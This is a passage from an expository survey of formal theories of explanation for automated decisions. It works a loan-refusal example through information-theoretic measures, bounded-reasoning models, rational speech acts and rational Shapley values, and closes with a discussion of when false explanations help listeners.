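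The fraction inside the logarithm is Chajewska and Halpern's ratio in another form. For Ana, the default has a ratio of 2.78, or 1.47 bits. Jung and Nardelli average such figures over all cases, which hides differences between individuals. For users who know only about income, the default flag and the address-mismatch flag both average 0.15 bits, so a program that reports one field to all of them has no reason to prefer either. If it chose the address, Ana would read that hers matches, which would make her refusal harder to understand.

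The prediction itself scores highest, since "you were refused" removes all uncertainty about whether Ana was refused. Jung and Nardelli avoid this by allowing only certain explanations, such as small groups of features.

### Finding the best features

To turn their measure into an algorithm, Jung and Nardelli assume that the features *x* follow a multivariate normal distribution, and that the prediction and the user summary are both weighted sums of features. An explanation reveals a set $\mathcal{E}$ of at most *s* features. The uncertainty about a normally distributed quantity depends only on its variance, so the explanation is worth

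$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2_{\hat{y}\mid u}}{\sigma^2_{\hat{y}\mid u,\mathcal{E}}}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the prediction for someone who knows only the summary, and the denominator is the variance that remains once they also know the features. The choice of features affects only the denominator, which equals the mean squared error of the best weighted sum of the summary and those features. The best explanation therefore comes from a regression with a cap on the number of features:

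$$\min_{\alpha,\;\|\beta\|_0 \le s} E\left[(\hat{y} - \alpha u - \beta^{T}x)^2\right].$$

Here $\|\beta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero weights in $\beta$, and the features with those weights form the explanation.

Suppose another lender's program calculates a score by adding an applicant's income, credit record and half their time at the current address. The three inputs are independent, and each has a variance of 1. For a user who knows the income, the score has a remaining variance of 1.25. Learning the credit record reduces this to 0.25 and provides 1.16 bits of information about the score, while learning the time at the address instead reduces it to 1 and provides 0.16 bits.

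In practice, the program averages over sample cases, and the user has to supply a summary for each one. Trying every group of features takes too long when there are many features, so Jung and Nardelli suggest the *Lasso*, a faster method that penalises the total size of the weights. They test the approach on an aerial photograph of Helsinki, using a model that predicts a pixel's brightness from its neighbours. The user summary is the neighbours' average brightness, which they calculated instead of asking a user for it.

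One can also use the measure to change the model instead of the explanation. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proposes training models whose predictions leave little uncertainty for someone with a given user summary. Someone who knows only whether an applicant has a default has about 0.38 bits of uncertainty about the loan decision. If the lender refused exactly those with a default, that person would have no uncertainty, but the lender would refuse 20% of applicants instead of 10.4%.

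These calculations use the true probabilities, so they assume that users know how often each prediction occurs with each summary and explanation, take in everything they read and update their beliefs perfectly. Carl, the clerk who has read Ana's whole file but doesn't know the rule, doesn't fit this description. The file determines the decision, so by this measure he has no uncertainty left and would gain 0 bits even from learning the rule.

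### Why an ideal reader gains nothing

Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman prove a general version of this result in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They consider an agent who has to choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *s*, such as whether a patient is ill. The agent first observes a signal *V*. An ideal Bayesian agent, who knows how signals and states go together, can expect a utility of

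$$R_V = E_{v}\left[\max_{a}\, E[u(a,s) \mid V = v]\right].$$

Let *X* be the features of a case, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and *Z* an explanation computed from the two. Then

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

An ideal agent who already sees the features and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation, whatever decision they face.

The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Suppose someone can produce signal *B* by processing signal *A*, perhaps adding random noise, without looking at the state of the world. Economists call *B* a *garbling* of *A*. Anyone who has *A* can then do at least as well as someone who has *B*, because they can produce *B* themselves and act on it. An agent with the features and the prediction can compute the explanation, so they can do at least as well as an agent who is also given it. An agent with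 all three can ignore the explanation, so they can do at least as well as an agent without it. The features and prediction are therefore equally good with or without the explanation.

For the same reason, if the agent sees all the model's inputs, even the prediction adds no information. The paper's proof covers explanations that the features and the prediction fully determine. Blackwell's theorem also covers methods like LIME that use randomly altered copies of the input, provided the random numbers are unrelated to the state.

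Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people an explanation "assumes irrationality" on their part. This conclusion is too strong, because a perfectly rational person may not meet the conditions of the proof.

Carl, for instance, does not know how many flags the model needs to refuse an applicant. He began by thinking one, two and three equally likely, and Ana's refusal rules out three. He can therefore only guess the decision on someone with one flag. Suppose somebody shows him Ana's Shapley scores, calculated with all applicants as the reference: 0.485 for low income, 0.485 for the default and −0.075 for the matching address. If one flag were enough for a refusal, the scores would have been about 0.277, 0.277 and −0.043. Carl can work this out, so he now knows that a refusal requires two flags and will predict an approval. The scores have raised his chance of being right from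 0.5 to 1, although his earlier reasoning contained no mistake.

The scores help because they depend on how the model treats other applicants. Someone who knows the model can calculate them from Ana's file, but Carl can't. Guo and colleagues argue that an *uninformed agent*, who has no idea how features, predictions and states are related, can benefit only from an explanation that directly reveals the state. Carl is better informed, since he can interpret the scores even though he can't predict them.

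Ana fails a different condition, because she hasn't seen all the inputs. An explanation that mentions the default tells her something she could not have worked out, and again she has not been irrational.

### When thinking has a cost

Even people who know the model and see all its inputs may not have the time or ability to work out what follows. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, include this cost in decision theory by letting an agent choose an algorithm *M* instead of an action. Its expected utility is

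$$EU(M) = \sum_s P(s)\,u\bigl(s,\,M(s),\,C(M,s)\bigr),$$

where *M*(*s*) is the action the algorithm produces and *C*(*M*, *s*) is its cost, such as its running time. The agent can also be unsure how long an algorithm will take or whether its answers are right.

In one of their examples, a secret number worth $1,000,000 is locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Somebody offers to tell an agent the first 20 digits. By the usual calculation, these digits are worth nothing because they do not change the probability of any secret number. But suppose the agent has time to try only 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, about a million. Without the digits, the agent's chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, and with them the agent is certain to succeed.

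Explanations can help in the same way. If someone has to decide whether a large number is prime, telling them one of its factors adds nothing they couldn't have calculated, but it lets them settle the question with a single division. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) extends the idea to conversations in which an agent learns a better algorithm. A clerk who has been adding up thousands of weighted features might learn that three of them decide nearly every case.

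Reading takes effort too. Halpern and Pass consider an agent who guesses a yes-or-no fact from a series of reports, gains 1 for a correct guess and loses *c* for each report read. If every report is right 80% of the time, the agent has an 80% chance of guessing correctly after reading one, and an 89.6% chance by following the majority of three. An agent who decides in advance how many to read will read only one if *c* is between 0.048 and 0.3. Halpern and Pass use such penalties to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions, and why two people who receive the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions. If Ana reads only the first line of a letter, the lender should mention the default there and her income later.

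Guo and colleagues model people who form wrong beliefs as working with a garbled version of the features. Such people may learn more easily from an explanation than from the features themselves.

### People who do not see every consequence

Halpern's account of mathematical explanation represents limited reasoning without measuring how much computation it takes. The explainee's set *K* can include impossible worlds, in which mathematical facts are false, so Halpern can compare explanations that are all mathematically certain. For example, the equation 4373 = 62² + 23² shows that 4373 is the sum of two squares. Halpern counts this as only a partial explanation for someone who knows Fermat's theorem, because they may think that 4373 would have been the sum of two squares even if the equation had been false. Similarly, one can show that a long polynomial *f*(*x*) equals 0 when *x* is 2 by doing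 the arithmetic, but Halpern thinks it is usually better to point out that *x* − 2 is a factor, because this makes it easier to see why *f*(2) is 0.

The same approach could represent a clerk who has every weight and feature of a complicated credit score but hasn't added them up. *K* would include impossible worlds in which the same weights and features give a different total, so the clerk could still learn something from the correct one. However, someone has to decide which impossible worlds to include, and the theory has no measure of how long the sum would take the clerk.

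### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the reasoner by specifying a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of methods that the agent can use to turn an observation into probabilities. The agent's uncertainty about *Y* after observing *X* is the average surprise under the best of these methods:

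$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} E\bigl[-\log_2 f[x](y)\bigr].$$

The *predictive* $\mathcal{V}$*-information* is the reduction in uncertainty compared with observing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The family must allow the agent to ignore the observation, so this quantity is never negative. If the family includes every possible method, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information.

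Processing *X* can't increase the ordinary information it carries about *Y*, but it can increase the usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same ordinary information about a topic, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message. A normal reader can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts it.

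In the loan example, a reader who can base a prediction on only one item in the file has 0.48 bits of uncertainty about the decision before opening it. Any single flag reduces this by about 0.10 bits, so a file with three flags contains only that much usable information for this reader. If the lender adds the line "number of flags: 2", the reader can use that line instead and predict the decision with certainty, which raises the usable information to 0.48 bits. Someone who could add the three flags would learn nothing new from the line. Explanations can therefore be valuable even to someone who has seen all the inputs.

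Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from samples if the predictive family is not too complex. For typical families, the possible error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of samples. But somebody still has to choose a family that describes the reader. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) applies the measure to images, where researchers can specify a class of imperfect observers and estimate how much information they could use for a task such as classification. Specifying such a class is easier than specifying what Ana can do with a letter.

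The definition also assumes that the reader has found the best method in the family, so it doesn't represent Carl, who could easily apply the two-flag rule but hasn't learned it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add the length of the method to the calculation. Among all programs *P* that run within a time limit *T*, they look for the one that minimises

$$|P| + E[\log_2 1/P(X)],$$

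where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average surprise that remains when it predicts the data *X*. They call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with this much computing time can learn. The remaining surprise is the part that looks random to that observer.

A clerk who has to account for a batch of loan decisions faces a similar choice. Suppose writing down the two-flag rule takes 20 more bits than writing down "the lender refuses 10.4% of applicants". The rule saves 0.48 bits per decision, so it is worth learning only if the clerk has at least 42 decisions to account for. A general rule may therefore be a poor explanation for someone who cares about a single case.

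Finzi and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the process that generated the data. They trained language models to predict what happens when a simple rule updates a row of 64 cells 48 times. Under one rule, the models quickly learned to predict the outcome. Under another, they made no progress, and the cells looked random. Under a third, they kept improving as training continued, because the patterns were complicated but partly learnable. All three rules are equally simple to write down, but for an observer who can't run them cell by cell, they differ in how much there is to learn. Epiplexity is a measure for choosing training data, and Finzi and colleagues note that it doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. To use it for explanations, someone would have to add a relevance condition.

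### Explaining to a particular kind of learner

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, judge an explanation by how much its recipient improves at a task. The recipient is a *target model*, which can be a person or a program. If its expected error is *e* before receiving the information and *e'* afterwards, the procedure that provided the information is *δ-interpretable* if

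$$e' \leq \delta \cdot e.$$

A smaller *δ* means a greater improvement. The target model must remain the same type throughout, so one that can only add up weighted features, for example, cannot use advice about how two features interact.

Someone who expects the lender to approve everybody is wrong about 10.4% of applicants. Learning the simplified rule that leaves out addresses reduces this to 6.4%, so *δ* is about 0.62. With the full rule, *δ* is 0. But someone who can consider only one flag at a time can't use either rule, and no single flag reduces their errors, because most applicants with any given flag still get the loan. The best *δ* they can achieve is 1.

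In one real case, Dhurandhar and colleagues gave an engineer at a semiconductor factory a list of at most four rules, based on data from 8,926 wafers. The engineer found and fixed a problem with gas flows, and the share of wafers that met the specification rose from 80% to 81%. The error fell from 20% to 19%, a *δ* of 0.95. This is encouraging, but it is one case without a comparison group. In another example, researchers added 19 diagnostic categories to a simple model of healthcare costs, which reduced its error from 103.64% of average spending to 95.83%. The model was still a weighted sum of features, but with more features, so the requirement to remain the same type of model can be quite loose.

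In *TIP*, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) compare the explainer to a teacher whom a parent judges by testing the child before and after a lesson. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the most complex model was not always the best teacher. How much the student model improved also depended on how complex the teacher was relative to it.

However, the definition does not require the information to come from the model being explained. An adviser who knew about the gas flows could have helped the engineer just as much. The test therefore needs a separate condition that the explanation be true of the model.

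### Measuring understanding itself

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, try to measure the explainee's understanding directly. They use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. An agent *X* with internal state *z* understands a phenomenon *p* to the degree

$$\kappa(X,p) = \frac{\hat{\kappa}\cdot c\cdot \phi\cdot \Upsilon_p\cdot I(z;p)}{K(p)}.$$

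The last part, *I*(*z*; *p*) / *K*(*p*), is the share of the information about *p* that the agent has. The other factors are:

- $\hat{\kappa}$ is 1 if the agent reports understanding *p*, and 0 otherwise.
- *c* measures how compactly the agent stores what it knows about *p*. If it uses 40 bits where 20 would do, *c* is 0.5.
- $\phi$ measures how far that knowledge overlaps with knowledge of other things.
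- $\Upsilon_p$ measures how well the agent performs in tests that require both knowledge of *p* and its background knowledge.

The effectiveness of an explanation is the explainee's understanding afterwards minus its understanding before. An explanation can be any sequence of observations, including a conversation. Cope and McBurney describe a game in which explainer and explainee cooperate to improve the explainee's understanding as much as possible.

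This protects Ana from a convincing falsehood, since believing that her address was the problem would not help her pass the tests. But because the factors are multiplied, the score is 0 if someone understands perfectly but says, out of modesty, that they don't. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, and the definition of a fair test relies on an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power, so at best the formula describes what a practical test should approximate.

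Researchers also use Kolmogorov complexity to study limits that apply to every reader. According to a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), an explanation must get some of a model's behaviour wrong if it is much shorter than the information that the model's outputs carry about its inputs. The theorem is a reason to expect errors in short explanations of complicated models, but it doesn't help the lender choose what to tell Ana and Ben.

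### Vocabulary and attention

All these approaches can fail if the explainee doesn't know the words. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* assumes that the listener already knows which variables exist and is unsure only how they are related, but it acknowledges that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener had never heard of. An applicant who doesn't know that lenders compare addresses needs to be told about the check before hearing its result.

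Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, represent the explainee's vocabulary directly. Their *bounded formal user* has a fixed set of concepts, a way of judging how far each applies to a case, and a limit on how complicated a combination of concepts can be. They count a model as interpretable to this user only if its concepts have the same meanings as the user's, its output depends only on those concepts, and it combines them in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement, even if every condition is clear.

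They test agreement about meaning by looking at changes. If the user judges that a change makes an object larger, that change must also increase the model's score for size. "Code 14" fails for Ana because it isn't in her vocabulary. A mismatch flag would fail in a subtler way if it appeared whenever someone wrote "St" instead of "Street", since applicants would not regard these as different addresses. Barbiero and colleagues build such requirements into the model instead of explaining it afterwards, and language models they built this way performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. However, the bounded formal user has no beliefs about a particular case, so the theory treats Ana and Ben alike if they share a vocabulary.

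Attention is harder to represent. Capping the number of features limits an explanation's length, but assumes that people read all of it. Halpern and Pass's reading costs can represent someone who stops reading early, but not someone who skims a sentence and misunderstands it.

| Formalism | Limits it represents | Limits it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information (Jung and Nardelli) | Missing facts about the case | Ignorance of the model, limited reasoning, vocabulary |
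| Costly computation (Halpern and Pass) | Missing facts, slow reasoning, the effort of reading | Vocabulary |
| Impossible worlds (Halpern) | Missing facts and mechanisms, consequences the explainee hasn't seen | The cost of reasoning, attention, vocabulary |
| $\mathcal{V}$-information (Xu and colleagues) | Restricted methods of prediction | Not having found the best available method |
| Target model (Dhurandhar and colleagues) | Restricted types of model, errors at the start | Attention |
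| Measure of understanding (Cope and McBurney) | Poorly stored, isolated or unused knowledge | Attention |
| Bounded formal user (Barbiero and colleagues) | Vocabulary, limits on complexity | What the user already knows about the case |

An explanation that suits a reader with one limit may not suit a reader with another. For a reader who wants to predict decisions and can use only one piece of information, the number of flags is the best choice. That number is nearly useless to Ana, who already knows that she has at least two flags and needs to find out which record to check.

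## What the explainee wants to achieve

The lender refuses two more applicants, Eva and Finn, whose files show the same flags as Ana's. Both know the lender's rule but none of their own flags, not even whether the lender counts their income as low, so they have the same beliefs about the refusal. They differ in what they can do about it. Eva has kept her old bank statements and could get a default struck off her record, but she has no way to earn more. Finn could take on extra shifts but has no grounds for disputing a default.

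Suppose getting the loan on a second application has a utility of 1, and the time and trouble of either remedy reduces utility by 0.7. A successful attempt then has a utility of 0.3, a failed one −0.7, and doing nothing 0. Contesting a default works only if Eva has a default and exactly one other flag. Among refused applicants, the probability of this is 0.064 / 0.104, or 0.615. This is below the 0.7 needed to justify the effort, so Eva does nothing, and Finn does nothing for the same reason.

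If the lender says "because of the default", Eva can rule out the combination of low income and a mismatch. Her chance of success rises to 0.064 / 0.072, or 0.889, so she contests the default, gets the loan and gains 0.3. "Because of low income" would lower her chance to 0.032 / 0.072, or 0.444, and she would still do nothing, so this explanation is worth 0 to her. For Finn, "because of low income" is worth more than "because of the default".

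| What the lender says | Eva's chance | Finn's chance | Gain for Eva | Gain for Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.615 | – | – |
| "Because of the default" | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Because of low income" | 0.444 | 0.889 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "Because of low income and the default" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Citing both flags persuades both of them to act, although their chances rise only to 0.8. They might still have all three flags, and then neither remedy would be enough.

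A measure based only on beliefs can't distinguish the default from the low income here. The two flags are equally common and interchangeable in the rule, so they have the same Shapley value, have the same explanatory power and provide the same number of bits of information.

### Speakers who think about listeners

Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard turn this kind of calculation into a general theory in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. They start from the *rational speech act* framework, a family of models from linguistics and psychology in which speakers and listeners reason about each other.

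The simplest character in the theory is a *literal listener*, who takes a message *m* at face value. Let *w* be a possible situation, meaning a causal model together with the values of its variables. The listener rules out every situation in which the message is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

$$P_0(w \mid m) \propto P(w)\cdot \mathbf{1}[m \text{ is true in } w].$$

"Because *X*" is true in a situation if *X* is an actual cause of the explanandum in that situation, which rules out the arbitrary answers that Kitcher and Salmon objected to. Harding and colleagues allow any account of actual causation that counts each of several sufficient causes as an actual cause. A default is therefore a cause of the refusal even for an applicant with all three flags, who would have been refused even without the default.

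The listener then chooses action *a* with probability $\pi_0(a \mid m)$, which is proportional to $\exp(\beta \cdot EU(a \mid m))$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the listener picks the best option. If $\beta$ is infinite, the listener always picks the best option, as Eva and Finn do.

A *speaker* who knows the real situation *w* can work out how well the listener will do after each message:

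$$U(m, w) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid m)\, u(a, w).$$

The listener acts on beliefs, but the speaker scores the action in the real situation. The speaker also takes into account the cost *C*(*m*) of producing and understanding the message, and chooses it with probability

$$P_S(m \mid w) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta_S\,[U(m, w) - C(m)]\bigr).$$

A *pragmatic listener* goes one step further and asks why the speaker chose this message:

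$$P_L(w \mid m) \propto P(w)\, P_S(m \mid w).$$

Suppose the lender is helpful, knows what Eva can do and names only one flag. If she had all three flags, citing the default would lead an Eva who took it literally to waste 0.7 on a hopeless dispute, so the lender would cite a different flag. If Eva realises this, she can infer from "because of the default" that she has only one other flag, and her chance of success rises from 0.889 to 1. The same kind of reasoning explains how the latecomer who had forgotten a birthday could learn something from a cause he already knew.

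The *goodness* of an explanation is what the pragmatic listener gains from it in the real situation:

$$G(m, w) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid m)\,u(a, w) - \sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a, w),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing *a* without an explanation. For Eva, the default scores 0.3 − 0 = 0.3.

### A thatched roof

Philosophers have listed the virtues of a good explanation, such as telling people something new, being brief and giving the right level of detail. Halpern and Pearl made novelty and brevity conditions in their 2005 definition of explanation. Harding and colleagues try to show that such virtues follow from usefulness.

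In their main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. A neighbour who also has a thatched roof asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but he doesn't know how fires start. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, both are needed, or either is enough. He is deciding whether to replace his own roof. Replacing it has a utility of 0, and keeping it has a utility of 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise.

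In fact, it takes both the thatch and the drought. "Because of the thatch" rules out drought alone, and "because of the drought" rules out thatch alone. Each message removes one of four equally likely possibilities, so they are equally informative. But drought alone is the only possibility in which he should keep his roof, so the message about the thatch is more useful. If $\beta$ is 1, a literal listener replaces the roof with probability 0.62 before hearing either message, 0.73 after hearing about the thatch, and 0.58 after hearing about the drought.

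The difference disappears if the neighbour always picks the best option. Keeping the roof has an expected utility of −0.5 from the start, so he would replace it whatever anyone told him, and both explanations would be worth 0. The example would work for such a neighbour only with different numbers. For instance, if keeping the roof were worth 4 when only drought matters, he would keep it until he heard about the thatch.

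A variation of the example shows how the theory accounts for the preference for new information. The neighbour may instead be wondering whether to move to a wetter area. If the speaker thinks the two decisions are equally likely, the thatch and the drought are equally good to mention. But if the neighbour already knows that drought causes fires, mentioning the drought improves neither decision, so the thatch is better. The theory has no rule against repeating known facts, but repeating them usually doesn't improve the listener's decision.

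How short an explanation should be depends on how much effort extra words take. Someone who only has to decide about his roof gains nothing from also hearing about the drought, so the shorter explanation is better if extra words take any effort at all. But if two roommates have both been drinking someone's milk, naming both is better unless the second name takes more effort than it is worth. The effort also depends on the wording. "The most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" may refer to the same short circuit as "the short circuit caused the fire", but it is usually harder to understand.

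The right level of detail in an explanation depends on what the explainee wants to do with it. In an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it is scarlet" is a true explanation, but "because it is red" is better for someone deciding which targets to buy, since any shade of red will work. A pragmatic listener can also infer that blue targets won't work, since otherwise the speaker would have said "because it is coloured".

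These derivations are less independent of the virtues than they look, because each example has its own payoffs. The buyer of targets gets 1 for choosing exactly the colours that work and 0 for anything else, which comes close to assuming that a good explanation identifies those colours. The theory is more informative about exceptions because it predicts when a virtue should stop mattering, whereas conditions such as Halpern and Pearl's have to hold in every case.

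### A game for unknown goals

Speakers often don't know why someone is asking. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose the *manipulation game*, in which the listener has to choose one variable to change. Someone then draws situations at random according to how likely they are, and the listener scores a point whenever changing that variable would have changed the explanandum. The utility of choosing variable *X* is therefore

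$$u(X, \mathcal{M}) = \sum_{c} P(c)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{some change to } X \text{ would change the explanandum in } c],$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the true causal model and *c* ranges over the possible contexts.

Suppose one house in ten has a thatched roof and there is a drought half the time. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so it scores 0.5, while changing the weather scores only 0.1. If either is enough, changing the roof still scores 0.5, but changing the weather scores 0.9. A literal listener who begins with the neighbour's four possibilities will change whichever cause the speaker names, so the speaker should name the thatch if both are needed and the drought if either is enough. In psychological experiments, people likewise tend to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needs both causes and the usual one when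 either would do.

In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues tested whether such choices depend on what the listener can do. Their 590 participants played a game show with a blue switch that came on 80% of the time and an orange one that came on 20%. After a round in which both came on, a teammate who didn't know these probabilities asked why the team had won or lost a point. The teammate could then influence one switch in the next round.

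Suppose the team wins a point only when both switches are on, and the teammate can turn one on by hand. Choosing orange then wins 80% of the time, and choosing blue wins 20% of the time. The best advice can also reverse even if the last round stays the same. Suppose the team instead loses a point if both switches are on. If the teammate can lower a switch's probability by 20 percentage points, orange is the better choice, because orange then never comes on. If the teammate can instead set a switch's probability to 10%, blue is better, because the team then avoids the loss 98% of the time, compared with 92% for orange.

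Across twelve conditions, people tended to cite the switch that was best to change. A model based only on usefulness to the teammate correlated at 0.61 with their choices, compared with 0.47 for one based only on accuracy. This is good evidence that goals influence explanations, although the participants had just chosen a switch to change themselves, which may have led them to think about which switch to change.

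However, the manipulation game is a poor substitute for Ana's goals. Its payoffs depend on the causal model but not on the actual flags. Ana knows the rule, so she already knows that changing any one flag would make a difference 32% of the time, and no fact about her file can improve her score. Carl, the clerk who doesn't know the rule, gains nothing either, because the flags are interchangeable and he can't choose a wrong one. Harding and colleagues suggest extending the game to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Carl would then gain from learning the rule, but Ana's default would have value only if the game also included questions about her own file.

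### Choosing whom to compare with

Watson brings goals into feature attribution through the choice of comparison cases. Ordinary Shapley values explain why a person's result differs from the average. His *rational Shapley values* compare the person only with cases from a *relevant subspace*, which the user defines by making three choices:

- an alternative outcome, such as approval instead of refusal;
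- which features to hold fixed or restrict, and to what values;
- a reference distribution for the remaining features.

Ana might want to know why the lender refused her when it approves other people with low incomes. Those people have no other flags, so her default scores 1 and her other features score 0. Someone with the same file who could raise only their income might compare themselves with approved applicants who have a default. Low income would then score 1.

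Watson considers three reference distributions. The *marginal* distribution ignores how the remaining features depend on the fixed ones, so it can include impossible cases, which an auditor may want to see. The *conditional* distribution preserves correlations, so the comparison cases are realistic. The *interventional* distribution suits planning because it describes what would happen if someone changed the fixed features. For example, someone who gets a better job may also start to save more. This distribution requires assumptions about what causes what.

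The user proposes several subspaces. For each one, the program draws comparison cases and calculates the Shapley values $\phi$. It then works out how probable the user would find each outcome *h* after seeing these values, and calculates the expected utility of the best action:

$$r = \max_a E[u(a, h) \mid \phi].$$

The program returns the scores from the subspace with the highest *r*. Watson gives no general method for proposing subspaces, because he thinks this depends on the case.

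Watson's clearest example uses German credit data. Ruth's predicted chance of being a good borrower is 0.73, just below the threshold of 0.74 but above the average of 0.70. Ordinary Shapley values would therefore explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she was refused. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. In this comparison, the size of her loan helped her slightly (a score of +0.061), but its duration counted against her (−0.115). She is equally willing to change either, so the scores give her a reason to ask for a shorter loan. They don't guarantee that a shorter loan would get her over the threshold, but she could check by running the model again.

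A medical example is less convincing. Bert and Ernie have identical records and a high predicted risk of their diabetes getting worse. Bert would rather cut down on fat and Ernie on carbohydrates. Each is compared with a different group, which gives Bert scores of 95 for body mass index and 29 for blood pressure, and Ernie scores of 43 and 67. Watson takes these scores to favor a low-fat diet for Bert and a low-carbohydrate diet for Ernie.

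But Bert's utilities already favour the low-fat diet, so the scores give him a reason for what he wanted to do anyway. The low-fat diet is worth 5 to him if his predicted risk falls below the threshold and −1 if it does not. The low-carbohydrate diet is worth 1 and −6 in the same cases. Unless the low-carbohydrate diet is much more likely to work, no explanation should change his mind.

### Good news and good advice

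Watson's remaining experiment concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. He trained a model to imitate it, using data on about 12,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, 94% were African American, compared with 60% of the whole dataset. He compared these defendants with 356 others who were aged 33 or under and had at least one earlier offence, but whose predicted risk was in the lower half. With the marginal distribution, the gap between Black and white defendants' scores for race was significantly larger in this comparison than in a comparison with everyone.

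He then imagines a 21-year-old Black defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Suing has a utility of 5 if the program is biased and −1 if it is not, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If *p* is the probability of bias, the expected utility of suing is 6*p* − 1. At the defendant's starting probability of 0.5, this is 2, so suing is already the better choice. It remains the better choice under both sets of Shapley values. Watson prefers the rational ones because they make bias seem more probable and so raise the expected utility.

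This is a strange reason to prefer them, because it means an explanation can score higher just by making someone's prospects look better. Suppose the ordinary scores raised *p* to 0.6 and the rational ones raised it to 0.8. The expected utility of suing would be 2.6 with the ordinary scores and 3.8 with the rational ones, but the defendant would sue in both cases and get the same result. The choice of comparison group doesn't affect whether COMPAS is biased.

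In other cases, this leads to worse decisions. Suppose Eva's file also showed an address mismatch. The explanation "because of the default" would still be true, but contesting the default would not reverse the refusal, since low income and a mismatch would be enough to refuse her.

| What the lender says | Expected utility of Eva's best action | What she actually gets |
|---|---|---|
| "Because of the default" | 0.189 | −0.7 |
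| "Because of low income" | 0 | 0 |

A program that maximised Eva's expected utility after the explanation would cite the default. If the program used the real file instead, as Harding and colleagues do, it would cite the low income and spare her the effort. Their measure also gives a negative score to the true statement about the default if Eva takes it literally.

Watson could reply that a rational person who knew how the program chose its comparisons would discount the encouraging result. This is right, but the algorithm works out the person's beliefs separately for each subspace. To include the discount, it would have to calculate those beliefs given that the program shows only the most encouraging result.

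Scoring an explanation in the real situation is practical only if somebody knows what that situation is. The lender can look up Eva's flags, but nobody can look up whether COMPAS is biased. An explainer who is unsure can average the score over the possible situations, weighting each by its probability given all the available evidence. The explainee's beliefs would then determine what they do, and the explainer's better-informed probabilities would determine how good that action is for them.

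### Useful falsehoods

A false explanation can lead to a good decision. Suppose contesting a default cost Eva 0.95 instead of 0.7. If she took the lender's letter literally, none of its "because" sentences would persuade her to act. The lender could persuade her by falsely claiming that everyone who clears a default gets a loan, and she would gain 0.05. Harding and colleagues' formula doesn't penalise this claim, because it penalises a falsehood only if it makes the listener's decision worse.

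In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with simulations. A listener has to choose one of three coloured shapes. Green adds 2 points to a shape's value, blue subtracts 2 and being a circle adds 1. Only the speaker knows these values, and the speaker may send one message about one feature. Claiming that circles are worth 2 is false, but it may lead the listener to pick the best shape.

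They compared three speakers. A *belief* speaker tries only to make the listener's beliefs more accurate. An *action* speaker tries to get the listener to pick the shape it judges best. A *combined* speaker chooses the message with the highest expected reward, as in Harding and colleagues' theory. The table also shows how well the listener would do using the same beliefs in other choices among three shapes.

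| Speaker | Choice the speaker has in mind | True messages | Reward across all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | None | 100% | 0.54 |
| Action | The three shapes on offer | 33% | 0.49 |
| Combined | The three shapes on offer | 36% | 0.52 |
| Action | All nine shapes | 44% | 0.75 |
| Combined | All nine shapes | 53% | 0.95 |

The falsehoods helped the listener in the short term. For the three shapes on offer, the combined speaker earned the listener 1.28 points on average and the belief speaker only 0.54. But the falsehoods also left the listener with beliefs that were slightly less useful elsewhere. Speakers who considered all nine shapes told the truth more often and were much more useful overall, and a combined speaker who always chose the best message for all nine told only the truth.

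This gives a helpful explainer a reason to be truthful when someone will use an explanation more than once, but it does not guarantee truthfulness. Even the combined speaker that considered all nine shapes sent false messages almost half the time when its choices were imperfect. The reason also may not apply to Eva, who may need to decide only once whether to contest a default. It is therefore safer to keep truth as a separate condition.

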